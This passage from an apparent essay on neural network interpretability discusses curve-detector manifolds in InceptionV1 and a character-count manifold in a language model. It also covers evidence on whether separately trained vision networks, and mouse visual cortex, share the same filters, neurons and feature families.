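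The manifold account explains SAE features better than it explains neurons. An SAE can use only a few directions at a time, so it tends to divide a manifold into short stretches, and Fel and colleagues regard the many separate curve features as an artefact of this. But the ten curve neurons are part of InceptionV1 itself, which was not trained to reconstruct anything from a few directions. Fel and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which detectors that tile a manifold are the best solution for a network that preserves similarities between its inputs. That result may not apply to InceptionV1, which was trained for classification.

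### The same pattern in a language model

A language model contains a similar structure. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to represent how many characters are already in the current line.

The researchers found ten features for this count, each active over a range that overlaps with the next feature's range. One responded at about 35–55 characters and another at about 45–65. When they averaged the model's activity for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variation. The first three harmonics of the InceptionV1 curve block also take up six dimensions, two for each harmonic.

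Gurnee and colleagues explain the shape as a compromise. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. Placing all the counts along one straight line would take few dimensions but leave neighbouring counts hard to distinguish, unless the largest counts produced enormous activity. A curve that bends through a handful of dimensions avoids both problems. In a simulation, 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, each attracting its near neighbours and repelling all the others, settled into a similar rippled curve. The researchers note that Gorton had already seen such ripples in InceptionV1's curve features.

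The language-model study also included a causal test. When the researchers replaced the activity in the six dimensions with the average for a different count, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Fel and colleagues only recorded how InceptionV1 responded to curves. A comparable test in InceptionV1 would move the activity along the curve manifold and check whether circle detectors and other later neurons respond as if the image had been rotated.

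The study also gives some evidence that SAEs don't keep adding features to cover a manifold, since dictionaries of different sizes divided the character counts in much the same way. Gurnee and colleagues suspect this is because the division begins at a fixed point, the start of the line. Curve orientations form a circle with no starting point, so the finding may not carry over to InceptionV1.

Gurnee and colleagues treat the ten features and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing, and the curve as the simpler one. This also makes the manifold and symmetry explanations largely compatible. Rotating a picture by an angle α moves the first harmonic by α, the second by 2α and the third by 3α. The relation f(g·x) = g·f(x) then holds for any angle, not just ten. On this view, a family of rotated detectors is a coarse version of a continuous symmetry.

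### What the explanations leave out

Neither idea explains why InceptionV1 has a curve manifold in the first place. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the block-sparse study, proposes in *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) that the geometry inside networks mirrors the structure of the world they learn from. For example, days of the week form circles in a network's activity. This may explain why orientation forms a loop, but the world has many continuous properties, and a network can't represent all of them equally well.

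Usefulness to later layers probably explains some of the selection. InceptionV1 combines curve detectors at different orientations into detectors for circles and evolutes, which it could not do if its curve detectors all had the same orientation or ignored orientation. To test this explanation, researchers could train networks on tasks in which orientation is irrelevant and see whether the curve family shrinks. The digit experiments by Bruintjes and colleagues come closest to this test, but their network still had to use the arrangement of strokes to tell digits apart.

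Fel and colleagues examined only curves in InceptionV1, so the manifold account has also had little testing on the model's other families. Hue forms a natural circle, and colour-contrast detectors, which vary in both hue and orientation, might lie on a two-dimensional surface. Circle detectors of different sizes are harder to explain this way, because they are mostly in different layers and a block describes the activity of one layer.

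Mirror-image pairs fit the symmetry account more easily than the manifold account. Rotating an S-curve on the page never turns it into its mirror image, so there is no obvious series of intermediate S-curves for a manifold to contain. Left- and right-facing dog heads are a less clear case, since a real head can turn gradually from one side to the other.

Families based on categories, such as the human and dog versions of one feature, are the least certain. In DINOv3, a newer image model trained without labels, Fel and colleagues found a block that ranges smoothly from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets. Some categories may therefore be regions of a continuous space. The researchers expect other kinds of structure, such as hierarchies, to need different methods.

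## Do the same features appear in other networks, and can later layers be classified?

Universality, the idea that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits, was one of the founding claims of the Circuits project. It can mean at least three things, any of which could be true without the others. Networks might use the same small spatial patterns in their weights, contain matching individual neurons, or contain the same families of neurons, such as curve detectors at every orientation, even if no two neurons match exactly.

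### The same spatial filters

In a convolutional layer, the weights from one input channel to one output channel form a small grid called a spatial filter. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, looked for common structure in these filters. They trained VGG-11, a plain network with eight convolutional layers, on ImageNet and calculated the spatial eigenvectors of each layer. These are patterns that add up, in different proportions, to every filter in the layer, ranked by how much of the variation they account for.

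From the second layer on, the leading patterns were nearly the same in every layer. The patterns spread out slightly with depth, and layers differed mainly in how heavily they used each one. The same patterns appeared with grids of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7, and on two other collections of small photographs. They even appeared, slightly distorted, when the training images had random labels, which the network could only memorise. Guth and Ménard then fixed the filters to five of these patterns and their negatives, and trained only the weights that combine channels. The network kept most of its accuracy.

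In ConvNeXt, a newer design, each channel has a single spatial filter, and a separate step mixes the channels at each position. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, studied eight "master key filters" that Babaiee and colleagues had extracted from a small version of ConvNeXt, whose main blocks contain 6,624 spatial filters. One of the eight blurs, one sharpens, and the other six measure how the signal changes from one point to the next. Lindeberg and colleagues replaced them with idealised filters based on the bell curve and its derivatives, and the network was almost as accurate on ImageNet as with filters learned from scratch.

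Features depend heavily on how a layer combines its channels, so a table of eight filters is not a table of features. For example, the second layer of InceptionV1 uses 1x1 filters, which have no spatial patterns, yet it contains several families of features.

Comparing how two networks combine channels is harder, because one network may spread across several neurons what the other represents in one. Guth and Ménard therefore first aligned the networks. They took the activities of the same layer in two networks, φ(x) and φ′(x), and found the rotation A that brings Aφ(x) closest to φ′(x) across many images. A neuron in the next layer with weights w then corresponds to one with weights Aw in the other network, since the two have nearly the same output. They compared the statistics of all the weights in a layer on a scale where 0 is the similarity expected after a random rotation and 1 is the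 highest similarity that sampling noise allows.

Networks trained on different sets of photographs combined channels similarly in the earlier layers, and the similarity decreased with depth. Networks trained on two different sets of random labels also resembled each other, up to about the fifth layer. But the similarity between a network trained on real labels and one trained on random labels was only about 0.2. All of these networks had identical, fixed spatial filters, so having the same filters doesn't guarantee having the same features.

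The similar scores also don't establish that the layers have matching neurons, because the alignment step allows rotations. Two layers can match perfectly after a rotation even if no neuron in one responds like any neuron in the other.

### The same neurons

Dravid and three colleagues looked for matching neurons directly in *Rosetta Neurons* (2023). They compared eight vision models, including convolutional networks, transformers and three image generators. Some had learned from labels, some from captions and some from images alone. The method has four steps:

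1. Create 1,600 images with one of the generators and run them through another model.
2. Record a map of each neuron's activity over each image, and resize the maps to the same grid.
3. Calculate the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other, across all images and positions.
4. Keep a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five closest matches.

To find neurons common to several models, the researchers kept the generator's neurons that had a partner in every other model, then grouped near-duplicates. This typically left around 50 shared concepts, including simple ones such as contours, shading and the colour red, and parts of things such as heads and hands. Several of the examples come from images of a single class, such as one breed of dog. Within one class, two neurons' activations could rise and fall together even if the neurons detect different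 things across a wider range of images.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, applied a stricter test to larger transformers, requiring each neuron to be the other's single best match. Their vision models had between 40,000 and 600,000 neurons. The number of shared neurons, R, followed

R = cN^α,

where N is the number of neurons in the model, c is a constant and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has 10^0.6, or about four, times as many shared ones. Their fraction of the total therefore falls to about 40% of what it was. Language models gave exponents in the same range. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend, so the growth doesn't come from larger networks simply offering more chances to match.

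Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent with a model in which features compete for neurons. The r-th most important feature has importance r^−β, where β is greater than 1. A network can isolate a feature by giving it a neuron that responds to little else, but its total budget for isolation is proportional to N. Isolating feature r to degree s brings a benefit of r^−β log(1 + s), so each further improvement is worth less. The best allocation is

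s = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to some rank r₀, and zero for the rest. These amounts add up to a total roughly proportional to r₀^β. Since the budget is proportional to N, r₀ grows as N^(1/β), and so does the number of features isolated well enough to match across networks. An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to β ≈ 1.7.

The exponent alone is weak support for this model, because a suitable β can produce any value between 0 and 1. The model also predicts that shared neurons become more selective as networks grow while the others do not, which is a better test. The researchers sampled neurons from OpenCLIP, a family of networks trained on images and text. They showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether it responded to one coherent feature. The proportion judged to do so rose with network size among shared neurons and fell among the rest. An AI judge is only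 a proxy for careful study of a neuron, but the same judge rated both groups.

Neither study singles out early layers, so the counts don't show how much of the 2020 catalogue other networks share. Matching neurons one at a time can also understate how similar two families are. Suppose one network has curve detectors at 0°, 36° and 72°, and another has them at 18°, 54° and 90°. Both families detect curves across a range of orientations, but most detectors fall halfway between two in the other network, so the individual matches are weak and somewhat arbitrary.

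### The same families

The Circuits team reported in Distill that every vision model they had explored in detail contained curve-detecting neurons. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 each have a set of these detectors covering all orientations. The sets appear 29–33% of the way through each network, close to their position in InceptionV1. The team reported only three candidate detectors in a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a dataset of scene images.

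Entezari and Bair (2019) had already found very similar units in AlexNet. In *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, they wanted to understand why some neurons in monkey visual cortex respond more to blurred shapes than to sharp ones. They showed AlexNet 2,534 drawings of simple shapes with different amounts of blur, then examined the photographs that most excited or suppressed each unit. Some units responded to a boundary between sharp texture and blur.

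Many of these units were not apparent from the drawings alone, because blurring a whole shape raises the response of one half of such a detector and lowers the response of the other. Entezari and Bair therefore inspected all 256 units in AlexNet's second convolutional layer. They judged that 36 (14%) mainly detected blur boundaries and another 16 did so secondarily. These counts are subjective, but the InceptionV1 catalogue couldn't have influenced them because it had not yet appeared.

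All of these are convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to pass information between patches of an image, are a more demanding test. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes SAE features, not neurons, in three vision transformers. In the second layer of one, the researchers found curve features that each respond to a particular angle and together cover all angles.

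They also traced how the transformer builds a detector for the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features feed a line detector, line detectors feed a simple curve detector, and line and curve detectors feed the final one. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in much the same order. However, the transformer analysis averages each feature over all positions in the image, so it shows which features contribute to the detector but not how they are arranged. That arrangement was central to the evidence in InceptionV1.

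Transformers also have features with no counterpart in the 2020 catalogue, such as position detectors. Each responds to a particular row, column or patch, and together they cover the whole image. They arise because a transformer receives explicit information about where each patch is, whereas a convolutional layer applies the same detectors everywhere. Dividing the image into patches also affects familiar features. For example, one corner detector in the first layer responds only when the corner fits inside a single patch.

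### Comparisons with animal vision

Entezari and Bair predicted that the visual cortex might also contain neurons for blur boundaries. Ding, Tran and colleagues have since found something similar in mice (*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, 2026). They recorded thousands of neurons while mice looked at 5,100 ImageNet photographs, then trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response. They used the network to design 20 images for each neuron that differed as much as possible while each keeping the predicted response at 85% or more of its maximum. When they showed these images to the mice, the real neurons responded about 75% as strongly as they did to the single best image.

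The images showed that, for many neurons, one part of the visual field had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain any piece of a particular texture. In about three-quarters of a random sample of 1,200 neurons, the preferred detail was finer in the flexible part than in the fixed part. Ding and colleagues also filled the outlines of photographed birds, and the backgrounds around them, with stripes. They predicted that 99% of the neurons would respond most strongly to an image with a boundary. The best boundary was a change in the fineness of the stripes alone for 39% of neurons, and a change in both fineness and direction for another 38%.

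The researchers studied the mouse using a convolutional network, so their findings might reflect the network rather than the mouse. The recordings from real neurons are good evidence against this for the two-part structure. Simulated cells of the two classic types also mostly responded best to a single set of stripes, so the stripe test doesn't automatically favour boundaries. But that test used the predictive model, not recordings from real neurons.

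Ding and colleagues compare the mouse neurons to high-low frequency detectors, but the resemblance is partial. In the mouse, the coarse side needs a specific pattern, whereas both sides in InceptionV1 draw on fairly general texture detectors. In the abstract of a preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), they suggested that universal representations govern biological and artificial vision. They dropped this claim from the published abstract, and in their discussion they propose only that the two may share this way of detecting boundaries.

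### Is there a periodic table?

Mendeleev's table was valuable partly because he could use its gaps to predict elements that chemists later found. Gaps in the catalogue's curve family similarly suggested missing features, and Gorton's SAEs found several of them. This is less impressive than finding a new element, because those features may only be slices of a continuous range.

Symmetry can predict missing members of a known family, but not which families should exist. For example, rotational symmetry would not have predicted the existence of high-low frequency detectors. A table of features would need another principle to predict families, perhaps based on which patterns are common in photographs and useful to later layers. It would also need to account for architecture, as the position detectors in transformers show.

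So far, the evidence supports the recurrence of only a few low-level features across networks, namely Gabor filters, colour contrasts, lines, curves and boundaries between fine and coarse texture. Researchers have studied most of the catalogue's other families much less. They could test the idea of a table of features more directly by searching for every family in several architectures trained on different kinds of images, and reporting the families they fail to find.

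### Can later layers be classified?

In later layers, many neurons respond to subjects instead of shapes. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes groups of these neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text. The groups include emotion neurons and region neurons, which respond to content associated with a part of the world. In a sample of 50 neurons from one layer, Goh and colleagues considered 76% interpretable (±12 percentage points) and said another 18% were polysemantic but had interpretable parts.

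That is a high proportion for a late layer. Olah's 2020 estimates for InceptionV1 imply that the team understood only about a quarter of the neurons beyond the first five layers, though the standards may have differed.

Region neurons form a looser group than curve detectors do. Curve detectors can be ordered by orientation, so a missing one is easy to notice. No simple change to a photograph turns one part of the world into another, so it is difficult to say when a list of region neurons is complete or whether a neuron for a single city belongs on it.

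The 2025 transformer study is a more systematic attempt to classify features at every depth. The researchers labelled 200 SAE features in each layer of three models, about 6,600 in total, and grouped similar ones into categories. Colours and lines dominated the early layers, and object parts and whole objects became more common later. One feature in the sixth layer responded to the foreheads of many different animals, and one near the end responded only to Granny Smith apples.

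In a separate test, the researchers and 16 non-experts rated a random mixture of features and neurons without knowing which was which. They found the SAE features easier to interpret than the neurons in every layer, though interpretability was generally lowest in the middle layers. Features in those layers included the narrow space between two objects and the vanishing point of a scene. Olah and colleagues had similar difficulty interpreting many units in mixed3b.

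Labeling most features also doesn't show that they fall into clear families. A category such as "objects" covers far more variety than "curves", and the researchers, like the Circuits team in 2020, created the categories themselves. Their cross-checking makes the labels more reliable, but it can't show that the boundaries between categories exist in the network.

Any classification of later layers will probably depend more on the training data. In the transformers, images of the same class activated increasingly similar sets of features in later layers, while images of different classes continued to share few. This fits Guth and Ménard's finding that networks trained on different photographs become less similar in later layers. Edge and curve detectors might still be useful in a network trained on medical scans, but a feature that recognises Granny Smith apples would be of little use.
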